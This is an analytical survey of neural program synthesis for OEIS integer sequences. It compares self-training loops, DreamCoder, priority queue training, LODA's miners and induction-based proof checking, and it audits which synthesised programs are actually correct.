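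Adding a local search, which takes little extra compute, more than made up for this. It also tests every program one symbol away from the search tree, and it raised the total at dimension 96 from 24,718 to 30,344. The table has no run that combines local search with dimension 64, so it doesn't show which size would be better with it.

Removing operators had by far the largest effect. Besides the variables, the smallest language has only 0, loop and two operators that add or subtract 1. Adding x and y takes three symbols in the usual language but five in the small one, where a loop has to start from y and add 1 x times. In the small language, a program that outputs a million also needs at least a million steps, too many for the checker's time limit. The drop to 9,965 therefore reflects both a harder search and slower programs.

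The extra constants were the numbers 3 to 10. In the usual language, 10 takes seven symbols, as in 2 + 2 × (2 + 2), so a single symbol for it makes some programs much shorter. But the new symbols also add to the choices at every step. Before training, the run with extra constants solved 13 percent fewer sequences than the usual one. After five rounds it was ahead, presumably because the network had learned when to use the constants. Its final lead of 1 percent is smaller than the difference between identical runs.

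The two runs that each kept only one kind of program finished nearly 4 percent ahead of the run that kept both. Differences due to chance are about as large, although both runs were also ahead after 5, 10, 15 and 20 rounds. One likely disadvantage of keeping both kinds is that the network is trained on two conflicting answers for the same target. For the triangular numbers, the smallest program begins x, y in reverse Polish notation and the fastest begins x, x. If the network gives each second symbol a probability of 1/2, each program becomes half as likely as it could be.

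*Alien Coding* nevertheless predicts that the two kinds of program will help each other in longer runs. This is plausible, because fast components such as a quick prime test matter more once the easy sequences have been solved. But no long run compared the two selection rules, and 20 rounds may well be too few for the benefit to appear.

### A second network

The clearest comparison in the translation runs is between the basic run and the extended run, which branched off after iteration 20 and added a second network. Both runs therefore started iteration 21 from the same solutions, which covered 34,420 sequences. In that iteration, the basic run found 272 new solutions and the extended run found 687.

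The second network had the same design but learned from a random half of the solutions, with twice as many training steps. Beam search always proposes the same 240 programs for a given target and set of weights, so running the first network twice would have added nothing. A network with different weights ranks programs differently. If the first network ranks a correct program 300th, beam search will normally miss it, but the second network may rank the same program 100th. Each network can then learn from the programs the other found in the next iteration.

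The extended run also used twice as much computation to generate programs. In iteration 21 it proposed 168.8 million programs, of which 32.5 million were distinct. The single network had produced 13.4 million distinct programs one iteration earlier. Two networks yielded about 21 new solutions per million distinct programs and one network yielded about 20, so the second network helped by supplying many more distinct programs. A fairer control would have given the single network the same computing time, for example with a beam twice as wide.

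### A longer time limit in the checker

For most of the extended run, a hybrid checker saved time by testing nearly all programs under a short limit of 1,000 time units per term, where one unit is roughly one processor instruction. It also computed only the first 20 values of any compr expression, so a program that used compr to list the primes would produce far fewer than the 58 primes in the encyclopedia.

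Programs that ran out of time after matching the beginning of a sequence could get a second, longer test. To limit computing time, the checker gave this test only to the smallest program for each set of opening terms. If a small wrong program and a longer correct one produced the same opening terms, the correct program never got the second test.

In iteration 159, the researchers switched to testing every program with 100,000 time units per term and 200 values of compr. New solutions rose from 178 in the previous iteration to 860, and checking time rose from 45 minutes to 6 hours. Hundreds of the new solutions were for sequences that combine primes with remainders, which fits the explanation that the old limits had blocked programs with compr.

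The two iterations were consecutive and used almost the same networks, so the new checker very probably caused the jump. But by iterations 175 to 180, the run averaged 199 new solutions per iteration, about the same as before the switch. The rate might have fallen further by then without the new checker, but most of the visible gain was a one-time addition of programs that the old checker had rejected.

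### A larger network against a faster one

From iteration 156, the extended run also used a network trained on a random quarter of the solutions, with four times as many training steps as the basic network. From iteration 170, it also used a larger network, with 1,024 units per layer instead of 512. In each iteration below, one of these networks ran alongside the same main network.

| Iteration | Additional network | Distinct programs (millions) | New solutions | New solutions per million |
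|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 | quarter of the data | 101.7 | 260 | 2.6 |
| 176 | larger | 79.7 | 195 | 2.4 |
| 177 | basic | 64.7 | 129 | 2.0 |
| 178 | quarter of the data | 99.7 | 190 | 1.9 |
| 179 | quarter of the data | 96.0 | 175 | 1.8 |
| 180 | quarter of the data | 106.2 | 244 | 2.3 |

Doubling the number of units roughly quadruples the number of weights in such a layer. The researchers gave the larger network fewer training steps and halved its beam to 120 programs so that each iteration would finish on time. Its programs were about as productive as those of the quarter-data network, but there were fewer of them. *Alien Coding* draws the same conclusion from a longer series of 12 iterations.

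The model of stalling explains why speed can matter more than precision. When success probabilities are small, a larger network that raises each by 20 percent but makes half as many attempts will find 40 percent fewer solutions.

The larger network was also at a disadvantage because it kept training from one iteration to the next, as the main network did, so the two probably proposed similar programs. The quarter-data network learned from a new random sample in each iteration, which made it more different from the main network. Because the comparison changes size, training and beam width together, it doesn't show that larger networks are worse in general.

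### Forked runs on a theorem-proving task

Gauthier and Urban later applied the loop to proofs in *Learning Conjecturing from Scratch*. In each of 16,197 problems, the automatic prover Z3 has to prove that the smallest and the fastest program for a sequence always give the same output. The network proposes properties that Z3 can use in a proof by induction. For the triangular numbers, one such property is that x × x + x is always twice the output of the loop program. The first properties came from a brute-force search, which solved 2,506 problems.

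Four runs followed. Each new run branched off partway through the previous one, which continued for a while under its old settings. The published totals therefore allow three comparisons between runs that continued from the same state.

| Changes at the fork | Gain under old settings | Gain under new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Also train on the fastest proofs and on examples with expanded definitions; stop filtering out false properties | 62 in 73 iterations | 265 in 60 iterations |
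| Propose complete lists of properties instead of combining single ones at random; drop the expanded definitions | 32 in 16 iterations | 161 in 40 iterations |
| Bring back the expanded definitions | 70 in 17 iterations | 161 in 99 iterations |

The first fork shows a large improvement, but several changes could have caused it. The third fork changes only one thing, and its totals show no clear benefit. However, those totals cover periods of very different lengths, and gains usually shrink as a run goes on.

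### Macros on the integer sequences

As the programs in the extended run grew longer, writing them took up to 12 hours per iteration, and many contained the same blocks of code several times. *Alien Coding* describes two further runs in which the system could define macros to name such blocks, as human programmers would.

In this system, a macro is any sequence of symbols, even one that isn't a complete program. For the sequence (2n)!/n!, the system defined the macro K D L B and used it three times. K stands for x and D L B for 1 + y, so the macro supplies two arguments to a preceding operator. A program for the cubes of palindromes used the macros B F F K K, which ends in the middle of a multiplication, and D F C D C C C, which is a complete program for the number 10.

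In the run with local macros, each program could define up to ten macros, which the system expanded before checking the program. The same name could mean different things in different programs, which may have made the macros harder to learn. In the run with global macros, all programs shared one list. After every iteration, the system added the ten most frequent sequences of symbols to the list and rewrote its training programs to use them. The network referred to a macro by writing its list number digit by digit.

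Both versions add 11 symbols to the language, so a program has 25 possible symbols at each step instead of 14. Suppose a program contains the same four-symbol block three times, and all symbols are equally likely. In the original language, these 12 symbols have a probability of 1 in 5.7 × 10^13. With a local macro, the network needs only eight symbols: four for the definition, one separator and three uses. Their probability is 1 in 1.5 × 10^11, about 370 times higher. But a 17-symbol program with no repetition becomes about 19,000 times less likely, because the 11 extra symbols lower the probability of the correct symbol at every step.

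An earlier version of the DreamCoder paper, by Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), describes this trade-off with a formula in which search effort is roughly breadth^depth. Breadth is the number of likely choices at each step, and depth is the size of the program. Named functions reduce the depth but increase the breadth, while training the network reduces the breadth. Extra symbols therefore slow the search much less when the policy is good. If named functions raise the breadth from 2 to 2.2, a 17-symbol program that doesn't need them becomes only about five times harder to find.

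The two macro runs did not establish whether macros help. At the same iteration number, both had solved more sequences than the extended run without macros. But they had used two networks since iteration 2 and switched to the slow checker in iterations 75 and 67, whereas the extended run added its second network in iteration 21 and switched checkers in iteration 159. These earlier changes alone could explain the lead, since both changes increased the number of new solutions in the extended run. Neither macro run had reached 100 iterations, and each had solved fewer than 2,800 sequences that the extended run had missed. Measuring the effect of macros would require a run without them on the same schedule.

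### DreamCoder's library

DreamCoder provides much better evidence that named functions can help. It starts with a set of basic functions and a collection of tasks, typically 100 to 200, from one area, such as editing text or drawing pictures. It then repeats a cycle of three phases.

In the wake phase, DreamCoder tries to solve a random batch of tasks. Its neural network takes a task's examples and estimates how likely each function is to appear in the solution. The search then tries programs from most to least probable and keeps up to five solutions per task.

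In the abstraction phase, DreamCoder searches for functions to add to its library that minimise the combined length of the library and the solutions. For example, if a ten-symbol fragment appears in six solutions, writing it out every time takes 60 symbols, while storing it once and calling it six times takes 16.

Useful functions are often hidden because two programs express the same idea differently. In one of DreamCoder's examples, one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts 1 from every number. They share a general function that applies some operation to each element, but this becomes clear only after both programs are rewritten. There are about 10^14 ways to rewrite each program, so DreamCoder stores them in a graph with a million nodes, which takes minutes to build. According to *MathDSL* (2024), a later method called Stitch does this step better in certain domains.

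In the dreaming phase, DreamCoder assembles random programs from the library and runs them to create new tasks. It searches for good solutions to these tasks and trains the network on those solutions and the ones from the wake phase. Unlike in the OEIS loop, any output can serve as a task.

The library can make programs much shorter. After six cycles, DreamCoder could sort a list with a program of five function calls, which it found in less than 10 minutes. The same program takes 32 calls when written in the original functions, and brute-force search would have needed more than 10^72 years to find it.

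Ellis and colleagues measured what each part contributes by removing either the library learning or the neural network and testing the system on tasks it had not trained on. They tested six areas, with five runs of the full system in each. The full system solved at least as many tasks as the best alternative in every area. The gap was largest for drawing pictures and building towers of blocks, where the full system solved nearly all the tasks and neither reduced version ever solved more than 60 percent.

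The DreamCoder paper also compared the system with versions that stored whole solutions in the library, and with an older system called EC2 that finds shared code without DreamCoder's extensive rewriting. The rewriting helped most with list processing and gave modest gains in drawing and tower building. On 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, DreamCoder solved 93.3 percent in its best run and 84.3 percent on average, while EC2 solved 86.6 percent in its best run and 81.1 percent on average. The gap between the best runs was about twice the gap between the averages.

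Deeper libraries, in which functions call other learned functions, were correlated with more solved tasks (correlation 0.79). This alone doesn't show that depth helps, since a system that solves more tasks also has more material for building a deep library. The ablations are stronger evidence because they remove only the library.

Several differences, including how the networks predict code, could explain why macros helped less with the integer sequences. DreamCoder's network makes one prediction per task, and each function's probability then depends only on the function that calls it and the argument it fills. The network can't learn a long block of code as a unit, so a library can help a lot. The translation network takes all the previous symbols into account. Once it has learned a common block, it can write the first few symbols and then complete the rest with high probability, which gives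 it some of the benefit of a macro without defining one.

The selection of functions also differs. DreamCoder adds a function only if it shortens the programs by more than it lengthens the library, while the run with global macros added ten frequent sequences after every iteration without this check. Ellis and colleagues also recommend tasks that share useful functions and range from easy to hard, and the encyclopedia as a whole may not meet this condition. The macro runs therefore don't contradict DreamCoder's results, and testing DreamCoder's selection method on the integer sequences would be more informative than further runs of the same kind.

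### Keeping the best programs or following the reward

Another choice is whether to store successful programs at all. *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training* (Abolafia, Norouzi and colleagues, 2018) compares a method that stores them against policy gradient learning and against a genetic algorithm, which starts with random programs and repeatedly combines and mutates the better ones.

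Priority queue training starts with a random network and an empty queue. The network generates programs, the queue keeps the ten best so far, and training makes those ten more probable. Abolafia and colleagues chose ten as a compromise, because a very small queue is too easy for the network to memorise and a large one can fill up with bad programs.

The programs were in BF, a language with eight commands that operate on a memory tape. Each program had 100 symbols, so there were about 10^90 possible programs. Unlike the OEIS checker, the scoring gave partial credit for outputs close to the right one. Every method got 25 runs on each of 26 tasks, such as reversing a list, and could execute up to 20 million programs per run.

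| Method | Average successes in 25 runs | Also correct on new test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random search | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Policy gradient | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Genetic algorithm | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| Priority queue | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| Policy gradient and priority queue | 12.9 | 5.4 |

Adding the queue to policy gradient learning nearly quadrupled its successes, but the queue alone did just as well as the combination. A policy gradient update uses a batch of samples once and then discards it, so a rare good program has only a brief influence. With the queue, the network keeps training on that program until the search has found ten better ones. Abolafia and colleagues were surprised that the queue works so well alone, and suggest that it saves progress while the network explores nearby programs.

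The genetic algorithm still did better on some tasks. It was the only method that solved the task of counting a given character, and it solved a Boolean logic task in 19 runs, against the queue's 15. The queue's lead also shrank on new test cases, because many of its programs fit only the cases used in training. On a task that involves removing a character, all 18 of the queue's programs that passed the training cases failed the new ones.

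With 25 runs per task, this study measures how much results vary by chance far better than the single runs on integer sequences. But each task had its own network, so the study could not test whether solving one target helps with another. The results suggest that keeping successes and retraining on them is valuable even without such transfer.

The study also shows why it is risky to rely on short runs. While tuning the methods, Abolafia and colleagues allowed only 5 million programs per run. On the character-removal task, the genetic algorithm succeeded in 12 of 25 runs and the queue in 5. With 20 million programs, the queue almost caught up, with 18 successes to the genetic algorithm's 21. The test cases also differed, so the larger budget may not be the only reason.

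### Learned and fixed program generators

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it helps to retrain the network that writes the programs. The experiment starts with two random networks and no targets. One network, the generator, writes programs in a language similar to BF, and the other, the learner, is trained to predict their output. The generator gets a high reward for programs whose output would change the learner in line with the learner's recent progress.

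As a control, the researchers trained the learner on programs drawn at random from a fixed distribution over the same language. Its predictions of natural data such as text and images improved much more slowly as computing power increased. The fixed distribution also rarely produced interesting programs. In 164 million samples, they found arithmetic sequences but no geometric, Fibonacci, quadratic or cubic ones. The trained generator had produced all of these by round 512, while fixed sampling would be expected to need more than 53,000 rounds to produce any of them.

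In a second test, Cowsik and colleagues checked whether the generator's programs improved over time, apart from any benefit of training the learner longer. They saved the generator at various stages and, for each stage, sampled a collection of 4.19 million programs from the versions up to that point. They then trained a new learner on each collection, using the same amount of data, and repeated this with four random seeds. Learners trained on collections from later stages predicted new text, audio and images better, so the generator's programs had become more useful.

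However, the fixed-sampling control differs from the full system in more than the generator's training. It also doesn't replay earlier programs or mutate those with high rewards. Part of the full system's advantage may therefore come from storing and editing good programs, which would be closer to what the priority queue and the genetic algorithm do.

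## Audits of the accepted programs

Every count of solved sequences so far relies on the checker, but a program can match every listed term without computing the sequence the entry describes.

Accepting a wrong program matters more in a loop than in a single search, because accepted programs become training data. The network learns the symbols of wrong and correct programs alike, and it may then copy the faulty part of a wrong program into programs for other sequences.

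### A faulty prime test that spread

The third of the 24 programs for the primes from the extended run in *Alien Coding* has an error of this kind. It keeps an odd number n if n divides 2^(n−1) − 1. This is another form of Fermat's test, so the program also wrongly accepts 341. Since 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 = 3 × 341, and 340 is a multiple of 10, 341 divides 2^340 − 1. The program still counted as a verified solution because the listed primes end before 341.

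By iteration 47, no stored program contained this test any more. It came back in iteration 64, and by iteration 89 it was part of 83 programs. Ten iterations later it was in only 12, and from iteration 115 in one. Nothing in the loop had identified the test as wrong. It disappeared because programs with other prime tests were smaller or faster. The most widely used prime program in iteration 89, which was part of 357 others, was

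compr(2 − loop(cond(x mod (1 + y), 0, x), x − 2, x), x).

The correct program divides each candidate number by every smaller number from 2 upwards, which is slow but always gives the right answer. It has 17 symbols and the faulty program has 25, so in this case the preference for small programs also favored the correct one.

The other target sequences limit how far such an error can spread. A program that uses the faulty primality test would fail the check on any sequence whose listed terms depend on whether 341 is prime, so the test can remain only in programs for sequences whose listed terms don't reach that case.

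### A hundred further terms

For many entries, the encyclopedia has a separate file of further terms that the loop never uses. Of the 27,987 solutions from the 2022 main run, 12,639 were for entries whose file had 100 further terms small enough to test. Gauthier and Urban ran these programs on those terms, and more than 92 percent matched all 100.

*Alien Coding* reports the same test for the extended run, where 40,577 of the 78,118 solved sequences had enough further terms.

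| | Smallest programs | Fastest programs |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 40,577 | 40,577 |
| Ran out of time | 14,701 | 11,056 |
| Finished | 25,876 | 29,521 |
| Share of finished programs that matched | 90.57% | 77.51% |
| Number that matched | about 23,440 | about 22,880 |

The two percentages cover different sets of sequences, so the gap between them may overstate how much more reliable the smallest programs are. Almost equal numbers of the smallest and fastest programs matched, but the fastest finished on 3,645 more sequences, which may be harder to get right. If the fastest program finished wherever the smallest one did, then on the sequences both finished, the smallest programs failed 9 percent of the time and the fastest between 12 and 26 percent. The smallest programs would still be more reliable, but perhaps only slightly.

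Both tests leave out sequences without enough further terms, including those with only a handful of known terms. A wrong program is most likely to pass on such short lists, so the error rate among all solutions is probably higher than in the tests.

### Why short programs hold up better

A short program is unlikely to match a long list by coincidence. There are 10^20 possible lists of 20 one-digit numbers but fewer than a billion programs with up to ten symbols, so at most one such list in 100 billion has a program that short. With up to seventeen symbols, the limit is about one list in a few thousand. With 25 symbols, there are more programs than lists, so this argument no longer rules out coincidence.

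The count assumes that the list is random, so it doesn't rule out nearly correct programs such as Fermat's test, which is short and follows a real mathematical pattern.

Selecting for speed removes some of this protection. The loop measures speed only on the listed terms, so a program can skip any computation that doesn't affect them. A program kept for its speed can also be any length, which leaves room for constants that work only for those terms.

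### Approximate constants, guessed bounds and short lists

*Alien Coding* names approximations of real numbers such as π as a common error. For example, a program for the multiples of π, rounded down, could use the fraction 355/113, which is too large by less than a third of a millionth. The program would give the right answer for every n up to 112, but at n = 113 it would give 355 instead of 354. An entry with 70 terms would not reveal the mistake, but 100 further terms would.

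A program in this language must also set the number of steps in a loop before the loop starts, and the system often guesses this number. One way it packs two numbers into one is to number the pairs in the order (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and so on. To unpack a number x, the program subtracts 1, then 2, then 3, for as long as it can. The number of subtractions grows roughly like the square root of 2x, but the language has no square root operation. The programs therefore use simple formulas such as 2 + x div 5, and *Alien Coding* reports more than 80 such formulas.

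Extra steps do no harm, so 2 + x div 5 is always enough. Some of the other formulas are too low for some inputs. For example, a hypothetical bound of 10 + x div 50 works up to x = 77 but allows only 11 steps for x = 78, which needs 12. A program with this fault would pass on any target that doesn't require unpacking a number above 77.

A guessed bound can also be correct for all inputs. The thirteenth prime program tests a number n by trying divisors only up to 3 + (n − 1) div 12. This limit is exactly enough for 25, where it is 5, and for 49, where it is 7. In general, a number that isn't prime has a prime divisor p with p² ≤ n. The limit reaches p if p² − 12p + 35 ≥ 0, or (p − 5)(p − 7) ≥ 0. This is true of every whole number except 6, which isn't prime. The program is therefore correct, although the checker can't distinguish it from one whose bound fails later.

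The "simplified" Ackermann function is an extreme case of a short list. The entry has only four terms, 1, 3, 7 and 61, because the next one is far too large to write out. The system's program was

loop(loop2(x + y, x, x, 2, 2) − x, x, 1).

The inner loop produces doubled Fibonacci numbers (2, 4, 6, 10, 16, 26, 42, 68, ...), counting from position 0. The outer loop starts at 1 and repeatedly replaces its value u with the number at position u, minus u. This gives 4 − 1 = 3, then 10 − 3 = 7, then 68 − 7 = 61. The next value is 13,114,940,639,623, but the correct term is 2^(2^(2^65536)) − 3.

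We can tell that this program is wrong without checking another term, because the Ackermann function grows faster than any function a program can compute using only loops whose number of steps is fixed before they start. Both `loop` and `loop2` work that way. The match is also weak evidence because there are about 10^12 programs with 13 symbols but only 10^8 lists of four numbers below 100, or about 10,000 programs per list on average.

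### Proving the prime test correct

Only a proof can show that a program is right for all inputs. Gauthier and Urban proved it for the prime test from the 2022 main run, which computes

((x × x!) mod (1 + x)) mod 2.

The claim is that this equals 1 if 1 + x is prime and 0 otherwise. Let n = 1 + x. Then x ≡ −1 (mod n).

The proof for prime n uses Wilson's theorem, which states that x! also behaves like −1. Each number from 1 to x has a partner in that range, and their product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For n = 7, the partners are 2 and 4 (product 8) and 3 and 5 (product 15). A number is its own partner only if n divides its square minus 1, which is the product of the numbers just below and just above it. Because n is prime, this is true only for 1 and x. The other numbers in x! cancel in pairs, so x! leaves the same remainder as x. Multiplying x! by x then gives (−1) × (−1)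 = 1, so the test outputs 1.

If n is neither prime nor the square of a prime, it is the product of two different numbers between 2 and x. Both appear in the product x!, so n divides x! and the remainder is 0. If n is the square of an odd prime p, then p and 2p are both at most x, so x! is divisible by p × 2p = 2n and the remainder is again 0.

The remaining case is n = 4, where x × x! = 3 × 6 = 18 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. The final "mod 2" turns this into 0 and doesn't change the result for any other number, so the program contains two symbols just for the number 4. For x = 0, the test also correctly gives 0, since 1 isn't prime.

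Gauthier and Urban's second proof concerns the program for the Catalan numbers,

loop(2 × (x − x div y + x), x, 1) div (1 + x).

The loop's values are 1, 2, 6 and 20, which are the numbers of ways to choose n things from 2n. The proof, by induction, checks the first value and then shows that if one value is right, so is the next. In step n, the loop multiplies the previous value by (4n − 2)/n, which is the correct ratio between neighboring values. The division never rounds because its result is a Catalan number.

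### Proving that two programs agree

More than 100,000 programs are too many to prove correct by hand, and most entries describe their sequences only in English. In *A Mathematical Benchmark for Inductive Theorem Provers*, Gauthier, Brown and colleagues (2023) avoid the need for a formal description by asking whether a sequence's smallest and fastest programs always produce the same terms.

Gauthier and colleagues started with 45,691 sequences solved in a 209-iteration run of the tree network. The two programs for a sequence differed in 34,171 cases, which gave 32,124 distinct equations after duplicates were merged. When an entry listed fewer than 100 terms, they ran both programs on the first 100 inputs. This eliminated 2,437 equations, about 8 percent, because the two programs disagreed and at least one must therefore be wrong. The check required no extra data from the encyclopedia. Of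 the remaining 29,687 equations, 5,435 had passed only part of the test because a program hit the time or size limit.

Some of the equations express well-known facts. For the powers of two, the smallest program doubles a number x times. The fastest program found doubles it x div 2 times, squares the result and doubles once more if x is odd. For x = 13, it computes 2^6 = 64, then 64² = 4,096, then 2 × 4,096 = 8,192, which takes eight steps instead of thirteen. Proving that the two programs always agree requires induction and the rule that 2^a × 2^b = 2^(a+b).

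The researchers used a set of tests to select 16,197 problems that probably need induction. They looked for loops whose number of steps depends on the input, and ran parts of the programs to exclude loops whose values repeat in a short cycle. A loop that runs x mod 3 times, for example, doesn't need induction, because it takes at most two steps and a prover can write out every case.

A proof of equality doesn't show that either program computes the intended sequence. The second and third prime programs in *Alien Coding* differ only in that the second multiplies by x before taking the remainder on division by 1 + x. Multiplying by x never changes whether that remainder is 0, so the two programs are equal for all inputs, and both wrongly list 341 as a prime.

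### A loop that invents properties for induction

CVC5, the best prover without help, solved only 504 of the 16,197 problems. An induction proof often needs a stronger or more convenient property than the equation, and finding it is the hard part. Gauthier and Urban trained a translation network to propose such properties in the forked runs compared earlier.

For each proposed property, the system adds one statement to the problem: if the property holds at 0 and carries over from every x to x + 1, then it holds for all x from 0 upwards. The prover Z3 then has 200 milliseconds to find a proof. For the triangular numbers, the property x × x + x = 2 × v(x), where v(x) is the loop program's output, holds at 0. Going from x to x + 1 increases both sides by 2 × (x + 1), so the property carries over. Halving both sides then gives the fast program's formula.

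The added statement is true for any property, so a false property can waste time but can't produce a false proof. An accepted proof covers all inputs, which removes the weakness of the OEIS checker. The loop therefore doesn't train on wrong answers unless there are errors in Z3 or in the translation of the problems.

Testing a proposal takes about 200 milliseconds, while testing a program takes less than one. The brute-force search that provided the first training examples took nine hours. It generated 4,000 simple properties per problem, tested them on small numbers, and tried 1,000 random groups of four. The table shows the totals for the four runs that followed.

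| Run | Solved at the start | Iterations | Solved at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,506 | 260 | 4,997 |
| 2 | 4,935 | 60 | 5,200 |
| 3 | 5,168 | 40 | 5,329 |
| 4 | 5,259 | 99 | 5,420 |

In the last two runs, the network wrote complete lists of properties, so each property could build on the ones before it. This matters because some proofs need as many as 11 properties. Together the runs took about three months and solved 5,565 problems, 34 percent of the total.

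The final network also retained nearly all the solutions the loop had found. In iteration 98 of the fourth run, it solved 5,372 problems in a single pass. By contrast, the 2022 tree network could solve only 60 of 100 previously solved sequences.

### One property, many proofs

The first run sped up sharply after iteration 41, and Gauthier and Urban trace part of the speedup to one property. One of the solved problems has a small program v that starts at 1 and computes 5v + 10 at each step, giving 1, 15, 85 and so on. The fast program uses a loop w that starts at 7 and multiplies by 5 at each step, giving 7, 35, 175 and so on. The claim is that v + 2 always equals w div 2.

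Induction on this equation alone fails because rounding loses information. If v + 2 = w div 2, then w could be 2v + 4 or 2v + 5. If w is 2v + 4, the next w is 10v + 20, and half of that is 5v + 10. But the next v plus 2 is 5v + 12, so the equation would no longer hold.

The new property states that each increase in v is twice the current w:

v(x + 1) = w(x) + v(x) + w(x).

A second part states that the multiplier in the fast program stays constant. The increase in v is 2w, and it is also 5v + 10 − v = 4v + 10, so w = 2v + 5. Half of this, rounded down, is v + 2, as claimed.

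The property contains none of the numbers in the problem, so it applies unchanged to other problems. The sequence 0, 4, 44, 444 increases by 4, 40 and 400, which is twice 2, 20 and 200. The sequence 0, 6, 42, 258 increases by 6, 36 and 216, which is twice 3, 18 and 108. One solution contained the main equation in iteration 42, 5 did in iteration 44, and 25 did by iteration 46. This is unusually direct evidence that learning one solution can make others easier to find, although 25 problems are a small share of the nearly 2,500 that the run added.

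### How much the loop adds to simple heuristics

Gauthier and Urban also gave provers properties that follow a fixed pattern. The simplest is that the two programs agree at x, and the next is that they agree at both x and x + 1. With ten seconds per problem, Z3 solved 1,806 problems with the first and 3,461 with the second. The best result was 4,064 problems, with agreement at four consecutive inputs. Fewer were solved with longer properties.

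Two inputs help so much partly because many fast programs treat even and odd numbers differently. For instance, the fast program for powers of two changes in a simple way when x increases by 2, but not when x increases by 1.

After three months of computation, the loop had solved 5,565 problems, less than 10 percent more than the 5,079 solved by all the heuristics and three provers together. The two approaches solved 6,351 problems between them, of which 1,272 were solved only by the loop and 786 only by the heuristics. The final trained network solved 5,372 problems, more than all the heuristics combined, using at most 48 seconds of proving time for each.

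Of the 16,197 equations, 9,846 remain unproved. Some may be false beyond the first 100 inputs, and a failed proof attempt doesn't reveal which.

### The 2022 programs in Lean

Moreira and Stubbs rechecked the 27,987 programs from the 2022 main run when they translated them into Lean for their library, Sequencelib. They ran each translated program on all the terms in its encyclopedia entry and, where the encyclopedia had a file of further terms, on a sample of 100 values from that file. They discarded any program that gave a wrong value.

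| Result | Programs |
|---|---|
| Accepted into the library | 25,457 |
| Disagreed with the encyclopedia | 2,462 |
| Skipped because the sequence starts at a negative index | 65 |
| Ran out of time | 3 |

The programs that disagreed make up 8.8 percent of the total. They had all matched their listed terms in 2022, so most of them probably failed on the sampled further terms. Changes to entries since then or differences in the translation could explain others.

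Sequencelib also contains more than 1.6 million theorems about these programs, or about 63 per sequence. Each states a program's output for one input, for example that the factorial program gives 120 for input 5. Lean's core checks every proof, so these values are certain. But the theorems don't cover other inputs, and they don't show that a program matches the entry's description.

When Moreira and Stubbs announced the library on a mailing list for the encyclopedia's contributors in January 2026, Andrei Zabolotskii objected that its programs had been accepted uncritically. He called the program for A105062 "almost surely incorrect" and suspected that it computes a different entry. He also named several sequences whose next terms nobody has been able to work out, and saw no reason to expect correct formulas for them. Moreira and Stubbs responded by labelling such sequences "low confidence"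 if they have few known terms.

Language models can now prove that statements about OEIS sequences hold for every n. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026) shares Lean proofs for some of the 492 open conjectures that a Google DeepMind team had translated from the encyclopedia. Proving the synthesised programs correct in this way would first require a formal definition of each intended sequence. Moreira and Stubbs are developing a system in which language models write these definitions from the English descriptions, and their early results suggest that it could cover 100,000 sequences or more.

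## The same targets attacked by other methods

Other researchers have searched for programs for the encyclopedia's sequences by mutating existing programs, training a network once on made-up sequences, or giving a language model each sequence's English description. If one of these methods did as well with similar resources, retraining from scratch would add little.

### LODA's miners

LODA, the volunteer project with a collection about as large as Gauthier and Urban's, searches with programs it calls miners. According to LODA's *News archive*, volunteers have been able to run them since May 2022 through BOINC, a platform for donating spare computing time.

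In the forum thread *What's this all about?* (2022), the administrator Simon Strandgaard called LODA's method "brute force". A miner changes an existing program and checks whether the result solves a new sequence or improves on a stored solution. LODA's release notes list other generators, including one that works from patterns and one that reads candidates from a file. At one point, half of the programs the miners mutated came from the newest solutions and half from the most recently modified ones.

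LODA is also a loop, since each accepted program becomes raw material for later candidates. The main difference is that its volunteers' miners did not use a trained network, at least until May 2023. The nearest equivalent, in a separate version of the miner, was a table of how often each sequence of three instructions occurred. Three additions in a row, for example, occurred 9,100 times. Such counts can make candidates look more like earlier solutions, but they do not depend on the target. By May 2023, the team had made its first finds with machine learning, but it considered the method too experimental for volunteers' computers.

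The collection wasn't built strictly from scratch. The miners generated "the majority" of the programs, according to the project description on Ecosyste.ms. Christian Krause, another administrator, wrote in *What is the research goal of LODA miner* (2022) that the team had also coded some by hand. In *140,000 Programs Milestone Reached*, ckrause (2025) announced that users had been able to submit programs through AI chatbots since October 2025, so some newer entries may come from language models. *Alien Coding* noted in 2023 that the LODA project had not yet fully described its methods and resources. It is unclear whether the miners started from handwritten programs, and the milestone announcements don't give the total computing time.

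### A richer language

LODA's language has more than 30 operations, including powers, greatest common divisors, digit sums and binomial coefficients (the number of ways to choose k things from n). It also accepts any whole number as a constant. The fourteen-symbol language needed two nested loops for A011000, the numbers of ways to choose 47 things. In LODA, two instructions are enough:

```
add $0,47
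bin $0,47
```

The first adds 47 to the input, which is in memory cell `$0`, and the second computes the binomial coefficient.

A further instruction, `seq`, runs the stored program for another sequence. A LODA program can therefore get the primes with one instruction, while Gauthier and Urban's system must include a prime test in each program that needs one. This gives LODA a library somewhat like DreamCoder's, with one function for every solved sequence. An error in one stored program affects every program that calls it, but replacing the faulty program repairs them all.

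Every LODA program eventually stops, because a loop can continue only while its counter decreases without going below zero. LODA is therefore not Turing-complete, unlike the language with `compr`. Some programs would still take far too long, so the miners limit the number of steps. The project has raised this limit in stages to 100 million.

### Growth without a trained network

LODA's announcements make it possible to estimate how fast the collection grew.

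| Programs | Announced | New programs per day since the previous milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 20 May 2022 | |
| 90,000 | 29 June 2022 | 250 |
| 100,000 | 3 October 2022 | 104 |
| 110,000 | 6 December 2022 | 156 |
| 120,000 | 26 May 2023 | 58 |
| 140,000 | 3 October 2025 | 23 |
| 150,000 | 14 February 2026 | 75 |

The BOINC project was a week old when LODA announced 80,000 programs, so most of them must predate the project. The slowest period includes a break of about ten months, during which the team added new operations to the language. The later recovery could be due to those operations, more volunteers or the chatbot submissions.

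By May 2023, LODA had collected 120,000 programs with almost no help from a trained network. Gauthier and Urban's runs had solved 84,587 sequences four months earlier. The comparison confirms that, with this many targets, steady growth is weak evidence that a network is still learning. It doesn't show that mutation is the better method, because LODA's language is richer and its computing time is unknown.

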